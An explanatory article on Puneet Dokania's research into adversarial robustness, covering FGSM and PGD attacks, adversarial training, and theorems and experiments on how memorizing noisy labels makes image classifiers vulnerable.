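# Puneet Dokania's work on adversarial robustness and benign overfitting

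## Dokania's two papers and the ideas they rest on

Puneet Dokania is a machine learning researcher at the University of Oxford and at Bosch, the German engineering company. Two of the papers he has co-written deal with adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. The change can be too small for a person to see.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), published the following year at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, examines whether memorizing wrong labels in the training data harms a neural network in ways its ordinary test score does not show. It concludes that memorizing these labels makes a network easier to fool with adversarial examples, although removing them does not by itself make the network robust. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) examines whether training that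 uses little computation can make a network resist adversarial examples without the sudden collapse in robustness seen with earlier methods of this kind. It finds that such training can, provided it first adds strong random noise to each image.

Dokania describes himself on his homepage as a senior researcher in Oxford's Torr Vision Group and Bosch's global lead for driving foundation models. He came to Bosch through its purchase of the startup Five AI. Amartya Sanyal, the first author of the ICLR paper, was then a doctoral student working with Dokania, and the other two authors are Varun Kanade and Philip Torr. Pau de Jorge, the first author of *Make Some Noise*, was a doctoral student whom Dokania co-supervised. Dokania is the last of that paper's seven authors, after Adel Bibi, Riccardo Volpi, Sanyal, Torr and Grégory Rogez. The first author has usually done most of the work, so it would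 be a mistake to read either paper as Dokania's personal view. ML Anthology lists 33 publications under *Dokania, Puneet K*, most of them on other subjects. One of these, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), is about safety training in language models.

### Natural error and adversarial error

A classifier's ordinary test score counts its mistakes on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Write x for an input, y for its correct label and f(x) for the classifier's answer. The natural error is the probability of a wrong answer on an example drawn at random:

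natural error = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

The adversarial error counts an example as lost if any input close enough to x gets a wrong answer:

adversarial error = P[ there is a z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε and f(z) ≠ y ]

The expression ‖z − x‖∞ means the largest change to any single coordinate. In an image, a coordinate is one color value of one pixel. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to 8. Robust accuracy is 100% minus the adversarial error.

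The adversarial error can never be lower than the natural error, since z = x always satisfies the condition. It is often far higher, even in networks trained to resist attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network misclassified about 13% of the unaltered test images, and about 54% when an attacker had a budget of 8/255.

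That 54% is a lower bound, because finding the exact adversarial error requires ruling out every z within the budget, which nobody can do for large networks. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) could do an exact check only for small networks on handwritten digits, and only at the smaller of their two budgets. Researchers instead run an attack and count how often it succeeds. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is, which causes much of the trouble with training methods that use little compute.

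### How the attacks work

The simplest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and the gradient of L with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the loss rises. FGSM keeps only the sign of each coordinate of that gradient and moves every coordinate by the full budget:

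x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

A classifier with two inputs, a and b, illustrates the attack. Its score is 2a − b, where a positive score means class one and a negative score means class two. The input (0.3, 0.5) belongs to class one and is classified correctly, with a score of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The loss rises as the score falls, and the score falls when a goes down and b goes up, so the signs are −1 for a and +1 for b. With a budget of 0.1, the attack changes the input to (0.2, 0.6), which scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and is classified as class two.

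FGSM moves both inputs by the same amount, although a counts twice as much as b. This is correct here because the budget applies to each coordinate separately, so leaving b unchanged would not allow a larger change to a. The score drops by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, which is the largest drop the budget allows. Random noise is much less effective, because only one of the four ways to move both coordinates by exactly 0.1 makes the score negative.

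If a linear classifier has n weights of average size m, FGSM shifts its score by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of coordinates even though the change to each one stays equally small. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this the main reason adversarial examples exist. They tested it on a linear classifier (logistic regression) that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%.

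For a linear classifier FGSM is the best possible attack, since the gradient points the same way everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, and one long step may overshoot or head somewhere harmless. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps of size α instead, computes the gradient afresh at each, and after every step pulls the result back inside the budget:

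xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

The symbol Π stands for the pulling back, which here means clipping. If a coordinate has moved more than ε from its original value, clipping returns it to that limit. PGD's extra steps help only when the loss is curved, so on the classifier 2a − b it ends at the same point as FGSM. Four steps of 0.03 would move the input to (0.18, 0.62), and clipping returns it to (0.2, 0.6).

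Attackers often start PGD from several random points within the budget and keep the best result. "PGD-50-10" means fifty steps and ten restarts. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. Their evidence was experimental and they offered no proof, but PGD became the usual test. De Jorge and colleagues use PGD-50-10 for their main results and add AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, as a further check.

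### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples made afresh as training goes on. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems. With θ for the network's weights and δ for the change to an image, the aim is

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) ]

The attacker's inner problem is to find the allowed change that hurts the current network most, and the defender's outer problem is to adjust the weights so that even this change does little harm. Training alternates between the two, attacking a batch of images and then updating the weights on the altered batch. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates the maximum with an attack such as PGD or FGSM.

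The compute needed for adversarial training depends largely on the choice of attack. Each attack step requires one forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight update requires one more. Seven-step PGD therefore takes eight passes per batch and FGSM takes two, compared with one for ordinary training. Wong and colleagues measured about 105 seconds per round of CIFAR-10 training for seven-step PGD and about 25 for FGSM, a ratio of 4.1, close to the 4 expected from the number of passes.

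FGSM training is also the older idea. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it in 2014 on handwritten digits and cut a network's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they tested it with FGSM, the same attack the network had trained on. De Jorge and colleagues recount later work showing that networks trained this way are still vulnerable to attacks with several steps.

### Wrong labels and benign overfitting

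Label noise means wrong labels in the training data, such as a picture of a cat labeled "dog". Theorists usually study uniform label noise, in which every example is equally likely to be mislabeled. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) describes this as a natural model of noise but not the most realistic one, since human labelers tend to make mistakes on particular images. A network interpolates its training data when it fits every example exactly, including those with wrong labels.

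Textbooks long treated interpolation of noisy data as the standard example of overfitting, in which a model learns the accidents of its training set and then predicts badly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how easily networks can fit such data. They replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained ordinary networks without changing any settings. One of them, a small version of the Inception network, reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, no better than guessing among ten classes. When they randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training example, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels rather than jumping straight to chance level. A network can evidently memorize the bad labels and still learn from the good ones,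 though its test accuracy suffers.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, gave the phenomenon its name. They studied a much simpler model, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. When there are more weights than training examples, many choices of weights fit the data exactly, and they took the choice with the smallest overall size. Whether it predicts well depends on how the inputs vary. Suppose they vary strongly in a few directions and very slightly in a great many others. The weights can then absorb the label noise along the many minor directions, where it barely affects predictions. The error that noise adds is, up to a constant factor, the variance of the noise times

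k/n + n/R

where n is the number of training examples, k the number of major directions and R the effective number of minor ones. With 1,000 examples, 10 major directions and 100,000 equal minor ones, this comes to 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and the overfitting does almost no harm. If there are only as many directions as examples, and all vary equally, the noise does lasting damage.

The same picture suggests that overfitting that is benign for natural error might not be benign for adversarial error. Natural inputs hardly move along the minor directions, so noise stored there seldom affects the natural error, but an attacker can push an input in any direction. Sanyal, Dokania and their co-authors set out to learn whether this kind of overfitting occurs in neural networks. For such networks the idea is only an intuition at this stage, since Bartlett and colleagues say that their assumptions fail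 there, even for very wide networks that behave almost linearly.

In regression theory, "benign" overfitting means that predictions come close to the best possible. The published abstract of *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?* uses the term more loosely, for networks that reach essentially zero training error on noisy labels and still do well on natural test data. Even in this looser sense, overfitting is not always benign. According to *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, a ResNet, a common type of image network, overfits benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, a far larger collection. Theorists are also still working out when linear models overfit benignly. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that the answer can depend on how the size of the weights is measured and on whether the data follow a bell curve.

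### Benign, robust and catastrophic overfitting

Three kinds of overfitting with confusingly similar names come up in this literature. Benign overfitting occurs in ordinary training on noisy labels, when the network fits the wrong labels but its natural error stays low. "Benign" refers only to natural error, and the same network's adversarial error may be very high.

Robust overfitting develops gradually during adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at a budget of 8/255. Its adversarial error on test images fell to 43.2% about halfway through training and then rose to 51.4% by the end, while its loss on the attacked training images kept falling. Natural test error improved slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so it did not reveal the overfitting. Early stopping was the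 best single remedy they found.

Catastrophic overfitting can occur in training with a single-step attack such as FGSM. Wong and colleagues coined the term for runs in which accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. One of their FGSM-trained networks classified 85% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly but none under PGD. After the collapse, the network still resists FGSM, so it has in effect learned to defend against only that attack. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, reports 0% robust accuracy for plain FGSM training and about 50% for training with ten-step PGD, a stronger attack.

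Rice and colleagues distinguish robust from catastrophic overfitting by running PGD on the training images. This immediately reveals catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, because a network with robust overfitting still resists attacks on the images it trained on and fails only on new ones. Fixing one problem does not necessarily fix the other. When they trained with FGSM for a long time, a step size of 10/255 led to catastrophic overfitting. A step size of 7/255 prevented it, but the adversarial error on test images still rose from 53.7% at its best to 59.8% at the end of training.

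## What the theorems prove about fitting wrong labels

When a network memorizes a wrong label, correctly labeled images nearby become vulnerable to attack. Suppose a training image of a 3 is mislabeled as an 8, and the network has memorized that label. An attacker who can turn another 3 into this image within the perturbation budget can make the network classify it as an 8. If there are enough wrong labels, spread widely enough, almost every image is close enough to a mislabeled one to be attacked this way. The main theorem of *How benign is benign overfitting?* makes this argument precise. Its conditions concern only the data, so it applies to every classifier that fits the training set perfectly, regardless of its architecture or training method.

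### Theorem 1: wrong labels in dense regions

A ball of radius ρ is the set of points within distance ρ of some center. (If distance means the largest change to any coordinate, the ball is a cube with sides of 2ρ.) The theorem assumes that K such balls together hold at least a share c₁ of the data, that each holds at least c₂/K, and that each contains inputs of only one class. Each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. If the number of training examples m satisfies

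m ≥ K/(η c₂) · ln(K/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m labels has an adversarial error of at least c₁ at a budget of 2ρ.

The proof first finds a mislabeled example in every ball. A random training example lands in a given ball with probability at least c₂/K and has a wrong label with probability η, so both happen with probability at least ηc₂/K. The chance that this happens for none of the m examples is at most

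(1 − ηc₂/K)ᵐ ≤ exp(−mηc₂/K) ≤ δ/K

where the last step uses the condition on m. There are K balls, so the chance that any of them lacks a mislabeled example is at most K · δ/K = δ.

Any input x in one of the balls shares that ball with a mislabeled training example z. Both lie within ρ of the center, so they are at most 2ρ apart. The classifier fits the training data, so it gives z its wrong label. That label is also wrong for x because the ball contains only one class, so an attacker can cause an error by moving x to z. Every input in the balls is vulnerable to this attack, and the balls hold at least c₁ of the data.

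Suppose the data fill 100 disjoint balls of equal mass, so that c₁ = c₂ = 1, with 1% label noise and 95% confidence. The theorem then requires 100/0.01 · ln(100/0.05) ≈ 10,000 × 7.6, or about 76,000 examples. About 760 of them have wrong labels. This averages more than seven per ball, because random draws are uneven and every ball must get at least one. The requirement rises to about 12.2 million examples with 10,000 balls, and halving the noise rate doubles the number required in either case.

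In this example the adversarial error is 100%, yet the natural error can be zero. A classifier could be wrong only at the mislabeled training points, and ordinary testing would not reveal these errors because a new input almost never coincides exactly with one of those points.

This applies to real images only if the balls exist. At a budget of 8/255, the balls have a radius of 4/255, so any two images in the same ball differ by at most 8/255 in every color value, which is rarely true of two different photographs. The paper notes that classifiers are in practice much more vulnerable than memorized noise alone would make them.

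### Theorems 2 and 3: the choice of representation

The paper's other two theorems concern representation, meaning the form in which a classifier receives its input. They address earlier arguments that robustness must reduce accuracy. Those arguments used data that no classifier could separate robustly, whereas in this paper's setting a robust classifier always exists. The 2020 preprint numbers the two theorems in the opposite order.

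In Theorem 2 the inputs are numbers between 0 and 2ⁿ that lie within 1/4 of certain integers. The correct label depends on a fixed, hidden set of bits in the binary form of the integer nearest the input. The label is 1 if an odd number of these bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the hidden bits are the last and the third from last, an input near 4 (binary 100) has label 1 and an input near 5 (binary 101) has label 0.

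One learner is limited to rules of this kind, called parity rules. It takes a majority vote among the noisy labels around each integer, then solves a system of linear equations to find the hidden bits. It cannot fit the wrong labels, because a parity rule gives every point near the same integer the same label. Given enough examples, it still reaches zero natural error, and zero adversarial error for any budget below 1/4, because a change that small never alters which integer is nearest.

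The other learner may choose any finite collection of intervals and answer 1 inside them and 0 outside. It can cut out each mislabeled point separately, so it can fit all the noise and keep its natural error at zero. But for any adversarial budget, however small, every classifier of this type that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least 0.1 if the training set is large enough. This follows from applying Theorem 1 to tiny intervals that together hold a tenth of the data. The proof uses a tenth, but the same argument would work with a larger share.

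The same noisy data can lead to either a robust classifier or a fragile one, both with zero natural error. The parity learner has a large advantage, though, because it knows the form of the correct rule in advance. The authors point out that a union of intervals shifted sideways is still a union of intervals, while parity rules lack this property. They suggest that invariances built into neural networks might hurt robustness in a similar way. Their example is one-dimensional, so it gives a reason to investigate that hypothesis but little evidence for it.

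Theorem 3 concerns data without label noise. The inputs are points in the plane, inside discs centered at (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on for one class, and at (2, 1), (3, 2) and so on for the other. A straight diagonal line separates the two classes. It passes about 0.354 from every center, and the discs' radius is only slightly smaller, so a perturbation budget just above 0.02 is enough to push some inputs across. A parity rule that rounds both coordinates and checks whether their sum is odd has a staircase-shaped boundary, which stays 0.5 away from every center. This rule's adversarial error is zero up to a budget of about 0.145.

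For linear classifiers, the theorem guarantees an adversarial error of at least 0.0005, or one input in 2,000. This proves that the effect exists but doesn't show how large it is. The bound is very loose for the diagonal line, where the geometry gives an error of about 14% at a budget of 0.145. The parity family has a slightly lower VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is, than the linear family, even though the staircase looks more complicated than the line.

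### A theorem without the balls

Daniel Paleka and Sanyal call the assumptions of Theorem 1 extremely strong in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*. They see no clear reason why such balls should exist even in CIFAR-10 or MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and give some evidence against the assumption that each ball contains a single class.

Their own theorem drops both assumptions. Choose any bounded region C, and let μ(C) be the share of the data inside it. Let N be its covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover it, where ρ is now the attacker's budget. If

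m ≥ 8N/(μ(C) η) · ln(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the training data has an adversarial error of at least μ(C)/4.

The quarter comes from halving twice. The proof first keeps only the more common class in C, which makes up at least half the data there. It then discards every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of that class. There are at most N such balls, so they hold at most half of the class. The remaining balls are dense enough for a mislabeled example to turn up in each, and the proof continues as before. In the example with 100 equal balls, this theorem needs about 660,000 examples to guarantee an adversarial error of 25%, while Theorem 1 needs 76,000 to guarantee 100%. This theorem improves on Theorem 1 when the data is spread very unevenly across the balls, because the number of examples required no longer depends on the lightest ball.

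Paleka and Sanyal use the same method of discarding sparse balls to compare random label noise with deliberate poisoning, in which an adversary chooses which mislabeled examples to plant. They prove that random noise at the same rate does at least half as much damage, counting only inputs close to a mislabeled example, if the attacker's perturbation budget doubles and the training set grows by roughly a logarithmic factor. For example, suppose a poisoner plants 100 wrong labels among 10,000 examples and makes half of all inputs vulnerable. To guarantee that a quarter of inputs are vulnerable at twice the budget, the formula requires about 304,000 examples with 1% random noise, or about 3,000 wrong labels.

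The general theorem's main weakness is the size of the covering number. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. At a budget of 0.2, the covering balls are cubes with sides of 0.2. Five fit along each axis, so covering all possible images takes 5⁷⁸⁴ cubes, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Paleka and Sanyal write that 10⁷⁸⁴ samples are needed. Experiments show the effect of label noise with 50,000 images, so the theorem cannot explain it under either figure.

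A smaller region may need far fewer examples. If 20% of the data lie in one cube with sides equal to the budget, about 15,000 examples with 1% noise guarantee an adversarial error of 5%, wherever the other inputs lie. Real images might also vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Paleka and Sanyal tested this idea against measured errors on CIFAR-10, where quadrupling the budget made up for a sevenfold reduction in noise. The theorem could explain this only if the images varied in fewer than two dimensions, which is not credible.

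A better proof can't remove the difficulty either without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal spread data evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and take a classifier that answers correctly everywhere except at the mislabeled training points. Even with 1.01ᵈ training examples, its adversarial error tends to zero as d grows. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are so far apart that almost no new input is close enough to a training example for an adversarial perturbation to reach it. For d = 3,072, the number of color values in a CIFAR-10 image, 1.01ᵈ is about 19 trillion.

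No one trains a classifier that is wrong at isolated points and right immediately beside them. Paleka and Sanyal therefore consider inductive bias, a learning algorithm's tendency to produce some classifiers rather than others that fit the data equally well. In their example, all the data lie on a horizontal line in the plane. One family of classifiers fits each wrong label with an isolated point. The other uses a T-shaped region, whose stem meets the line at the mislabeled example and whose head extends above the neighboring inputs. An attacker can push any of those neighbors upward into the head. With the T-shaped family, a handful of wrong labels can make a constant share of inputs vulnerable, whereas with the other family that share shrinks as the attacker's perturbation budget does.

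They conjecture that neural networks have a harmful bias of this kind. For a network with one hidden layer of k neurons, they expect the adversarial error to stay above a fixed constant once the training set size reaches a polynomial in k and d, divided by the noise rate η. This would replace an exponential requirement with one that real datasets might meet.

### Regression results that find harm

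Other theorists have avoided the exponential requirement by analyzing a particular learner. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study the linear regression setting in which Bartlett and colleagues first described benign overfitting. They consider the smallest weights that fit the data. As the training set grows, the ordinary error of these weights goes to zero, but their error under attack grows without limit, even though the true function is robust.

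Large weights make the model vulnerable to attack. If an attacker can move the input by a distance α, the expected squared error rises by at least α² times the squared length of the weight vector. Fitting noise along the minor directions takes large weights because the inputs barely vary there. Up to a constant factor, the squared length of the weight vector is at least nσ²/V, where n is the number of examples, σ² is the variance of the noise and V is the total variance of the inputs along those directions.

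In the earlier case with 1,000 examples and 100,000 minor directions, noise of variance 1 adds about 0.02 to the ordinary squared error. If each minor direction has a variance of 0.0001, then V = 10. Ignoring constants, the squared length of the weights is about 1,000/10 = 100, so an attack of length 0.1 adds about 1 to the squared error, fifty times as much as the noise. This confirms, for linear regression, the intuition that an attacker can exploit directions in which natural inputs hardly vary.

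Hao and Zhang also prove that without label noise the fitted weights stay bounded and the problem disappears. With noise, under some further conditions, any penalty on large weights that is strong enough to keep the error under attack bounded makes the ordinary error shrink much more slowly. They extend the main result to very wide two-layer networks, but only when training changes the weights so little that the network behaves almost linearly.

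*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) shows that changing the learner does not make it safe to fit the noise, at least for smooth functions of a fixed number of variables d with inputs spread fairly evenly over a cube. Its lower bound covers every method that fits the data exactly. An attacker can move an input to whichever training point within reach has the largest noise, and the fitted function reproduces that noise. Once the attacker's reach r is about n^(−1/d), where n is the number of training points, there is typically a training point within reach, and the worst-case error stops going to zero. With a slightly longer reach, the error grows without limit, and always predicting zero would be better.

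More data makes methods that fit the data exactly less robust, because it puts more noisy points within an attack's reach. Extra dimensions help by spreading the points out. With 10,000 examples and ignoring constants, the critical reach is 0.01 in two dimensions but about 0.4 in ten. Fitting the data approximately does not help much unless the permitted gap between the fit and the labels grows at least roughly as fast as the square root of log n, where n is the number of examples. In one of Peng and Yang's simulations, with a single input variable and 80 examples, a method that fits the data exactly had a median error of 0.093 without an attack and 0.827 at a reach of 0.05. The median error of a standard smoothing method rose from 0.072 to 0.158.

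### Adversarial training that overfits benignly

Other theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) consider two clusters of data, one for each class, with a small share η of the labels wrong. They prove that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still have an adversarial error close to η. This is nearly the lowest possible error because the test labels contain the same noise. They confirmed the result in simulations with 50 training examples and 10% noise.

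Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) report in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that Wang and colleagues extended this result to two-layer networks in 2024. The 2026 paper's own theorem covers a simplified vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. One patch carries the class signal and the others contain random noise. The network reaches nearly zero training loss under attack and a low adversarial error on new data. All the labels are correct, so "overfitting" here does not involve memorizing wrong labels, and the result does not contradict Theorem 1.

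Dimension explains most of the apparent conflict over wrong labels. Chen and colleagues require the number of dimensions to exceed roughly the square of the number of examples. Training points are then so far apart that a mislabeled one is far from nearly all new inputs, and the dense balls of Theorem 1 do not exist at that sample size. Peng and Yang instead hold the dimension fixed while the data grow, so every input eventually has mislabeled points close to it. Real image sets fit neither assumption well. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the first condition would require roughly 2.5 billion dimensions, but each image has only 3,072 color values. The 50,000 images are also far too few to fill a 3,072-dimensional space.

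The high-dimensional results also limit the size of the perturbation relative to the signal. In Chen and colleagues' setting, the distance between the two clusters must grow with the dimension, and the perturbation budget must stay below the margin that separates the training classes. For vision transformers, Zhang, Ding and colleagues prove that once the budget reaches the strength of the signal, every classifier has an adversarial error of at least 25%. Hao and Zhang also work in high dimensions, but they keep the true function bounded while the fitted weights grow. They attribute the difference between their result and Chen and colleagues' to the level of noise. Hao and Zhang also measure squared error, which can grow without limit, whereas Chen and colleagues only need the classifier's output to stay on the correct side of a boundary.

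Adversarial training matters less than the titles of these papers suggest. For linear classifiers facing attacks of limited Euclidean length, Chen and colleagues' definitions imply that adversarial and ordinary training eventually reach the same boundary, because the attack reduces every example's margin by the same amount. The robustness then comes from the arrangement of the data. Where the dense balls of Theorem 1 exist, adversarial training can make a classifier robust across them only if some wrong labels go unlearned.

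## What experiments with wrong labels found

Theorem 1 predicts poor adversarial robustness when training data form dense clusters with a wrong label in each. *How benign is benign overfitting?* first tests this on toy-MNIST, an artificial problem with just two clusters. The authors made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to a single handwritten 0 or a single handwritten 1 from MNIST. They flipped a share of the labels and trained a small network, aiming for zero training error. Then they attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at a perturbation budget of 64/255, a quarter of the range from black to white.

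The outcome depended on the variance of the pixel noise, because a network can memorize a wrong label only if it can distinguish that image from its neighbors. At a variance of 0.1, the copies were too alike for the network to fit the wrong labels, and both natural and adversarial error stayed low. At 0.5, it fitted every label, and natural error rose, but adversarial error rose more. At 0.3, both errors were zero until the network began to memorize the wrong labels. Adversarial error then climbed rapidly, while natural error stayed very low. The preprint of *How benign is benign overfitting?* describes this last pattern at a variance of 1 instead, so the exact value probably depends on the set-up.

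Toy-MNIST is good evidence that the wrong labels cause the vulnerability, since the problem is trivially easy without them. But the attack in the theorem's proof, which moves an input onto a mislabeled training image, can't explain the result, because no two images in toy-MNIST are close enough. At a variance of 0.3, two copies of the same digit differ by less than the perturbation budget in only about a quarter of their 784 pixels, and the attack would need this to hold for all of them. The network must have applied the wrong labels to inputs well beyond the mislabeled images.

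*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* then reports experiments with randomized labels in the full MNIST set and in CIFAR-10, where three common types of image network (ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19) were trained. In every case, adversarial error jumped as the noise rate rose, while natural error grew much more slowly. Reading roughly from the DenseNet121 graph, adversarial error reached 80% at a budget of 0.004 (about 1/255) with 10% noise, and at 0.001 with 70% noise. The effect is visible only at such small budgets, because at 8/255 a network with ordinary training gets almost every attacked image wrong even if all its training labels were correct.

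### Where the adversarial examples lie

Dokania and his coauthors examined the attack on toy-MNIST by projecting the network's activations just before its last layer onto two dimensions. Most of the adversarial examples were close to mislabeled training images. For instance, 0s that the attack made the network classify as 1s lay near 0s whose training label was 1. These images are far apart in pixel space but close in the network's representation, so the theorem's account of an input moving toward a mislabeled neighbor seems to hold in that representation.

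The projections also suggest why it helps to stop training early. By iteration 20, the network classified the correctly labeled images well but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. By iteration 160, it had fitted all the wrong labels, and there were many more adversarial examples. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues saw the same order of learning on CIFAR-10 with 20% and 40% wrong labels in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels* (2021). Accuracy on the mislabeled images rose quickly only after about 60 of the 100 passes through the data. They also sampled 100 points close to mislabeled images. The network's confidence on these points rose at around the same stage, so it was learning the regions around the mislabeled images as well as the images themselves.

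Paleka and Sanyal examined the shape of these neighborhoods in a small example. They drew 50 points that vary widely in two dimensions and hardly at all in a third, flipped 10% of the labels, and trained a network with one hidden layer until it fitted every label. On the plane where the data lay, the wrong labels affected only small patches. But a shift of 0.04 off the plane moved nearly every point into the region of one class, and a shift in the opposite direction moved it into the region of the other. An attacker could therefore change the network's prediction for almost any point. This is the T-shaped pattern from their theory, and it appeared in all three runs. It may explain why wrong labels do so much more damage in practice than any theorem guarantees, although images have far more than three dimensions.

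*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) suggests a related mechanism. Three models trained on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, lost their preference for low-frequency features, such as broad shapes, as the share of random labels grew. Small perturbations disturb high-frequency features more easily.

### How much noise adversarial training avoids

If memorizing wrong labels makes a network fragile, a robust network should leave some of them unlearned. In the ICLR paper, Dokania and his coauthors found several wrong labels already present in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks fitted all of these labels under ordinary training, but none under standard adversarial training or TRADES, a variant that trains on the unaltered images and adds a penalty if an attack changes the network's output.

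This evidence is weaker than it looks. According to a footnote in the preprint, the authors inspected all the training errors of their robust models by hand. If they found the wrong labels this way, they would have missed any that the robust models had fitted.

Their test with artificial noise does not have this problem. They gave random labels to 15% of the 60,000 MNIST training images, or 9,000 images. About one in ten of those labels would be correct by chance, which leaves roughly 8,100 wrong ones. An ordinary network reached 100% training accuracy, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, of which 994 had wrong labels. Nearly all its errors were therefore on wrongly labeled images, but the paper's phrase "Robust training ignores label noise" is too strong, because the network still fitted about 7,100 of the wrong labels, or 88%.

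Zhu and colleagues found a larger effect. In their experiments, ordinary training eventually fitted correct and incorrect labels equally well. Adversarial training left a wide gap between the two, especially on MNIST, where adversarial training on noisy labels gave about the same natural accuracy as training without noise. On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels still reduced accuracy to some extent.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to smoothing. Adversarial training teaches the network to give the same answer everywhere near each training image, and correctly labeled images outnumber the mislabeled ones around them. Different photographs are rarely within 8/255 of each other, so the smoothing presumably works through features that the images share. Smoothing leaves mislabeled images easy to attack, often in a single PGD step, and the researchers suggest counting the steps to find labeling mistakes.

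Adversarial training can still memorize large amounts of label noise. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained a large network with a perturbation budget of 8/255. PGD training failed to converge, but TRADES reached nearly 100% training accuracy, even under attack. TRADES can first learn the unaltered images and then make its predictions robust. PGD training uses attacked images from the start, which makes its gradients unstable. When Dong and colleagues started with the ordinary loss and gradually introduced the adversarial loss, PGD training also fitted the random labels.

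A robust network's failure to learn wrong labels thus depends on the training method rather than on a fixed limit to the network's capacity. With the original labels, both methods reached almost 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they presumably fitted most of the labeling mistakes already in that set.

Later papers disagree about whether wrong labels always hurt adversarial training. *Nrat* reports that the performance of adversarial training typically degrades as the noise rate rises. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *NoiLin*, argue that wrong labels are not always harmful and propose adding some to improve adversarial training. Dong and colleagues suggest how both could be right. Ordinary labels train the network to be completely certain, which is a mistake for an attacked image close to the boundary between two classes. They trace robust overfitting to the memorization of such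 labels, and a method that discourages overconfident answers largely removed it in their experiments.

### The cost to rare images

A photograph of an unusual cat poses much the same problem for a network as a dog mislabeled "cat", because few other training images support the label. But similar unusual cats may appear in the test set. A network that memorizes neither image becomes more robust but gets those test images wrong.

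The ICLR paper measures rarity with a score called self-influence, or memorization. For a training image i with label y it is

P[ network answers y, trained with i ] − P[ network answers y, trained without i ]

An image's self-influence is 0.8 if networks label it correctly 95% of the time when trained on it and 15% of the time otherwise. An ordinary picture of a cat scores close to zero, because networks can learn to classify it from the other cat pictures. The training images that only the adversarially trained network got wrong had higher self-influence than average. The test images it got wrong also tended to depend heavily on one training image.

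Accuracy on unaltered images fell as the training budget grew. These figures are for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

| Training budget (ℓ2) | 0 (ordinary training) | 0.25 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 95.25% | 92.77% | 81.62% |
| Training accuracy | 99.98% | 97.23% | 86.03% |

An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change rather than the change to each pixel. A length of 1.0, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each color value by about 4.6/255. At that budget, the network misclassified about 7,000 of the 50,000 training images. CIFAR-10 has far fewer wrong labels than that, so most of these images must have been correctly labeled. The self-influence scores show that rare images are overrepresented among the misclassified ones, but not that rarity explains the whole loss in accuracy.

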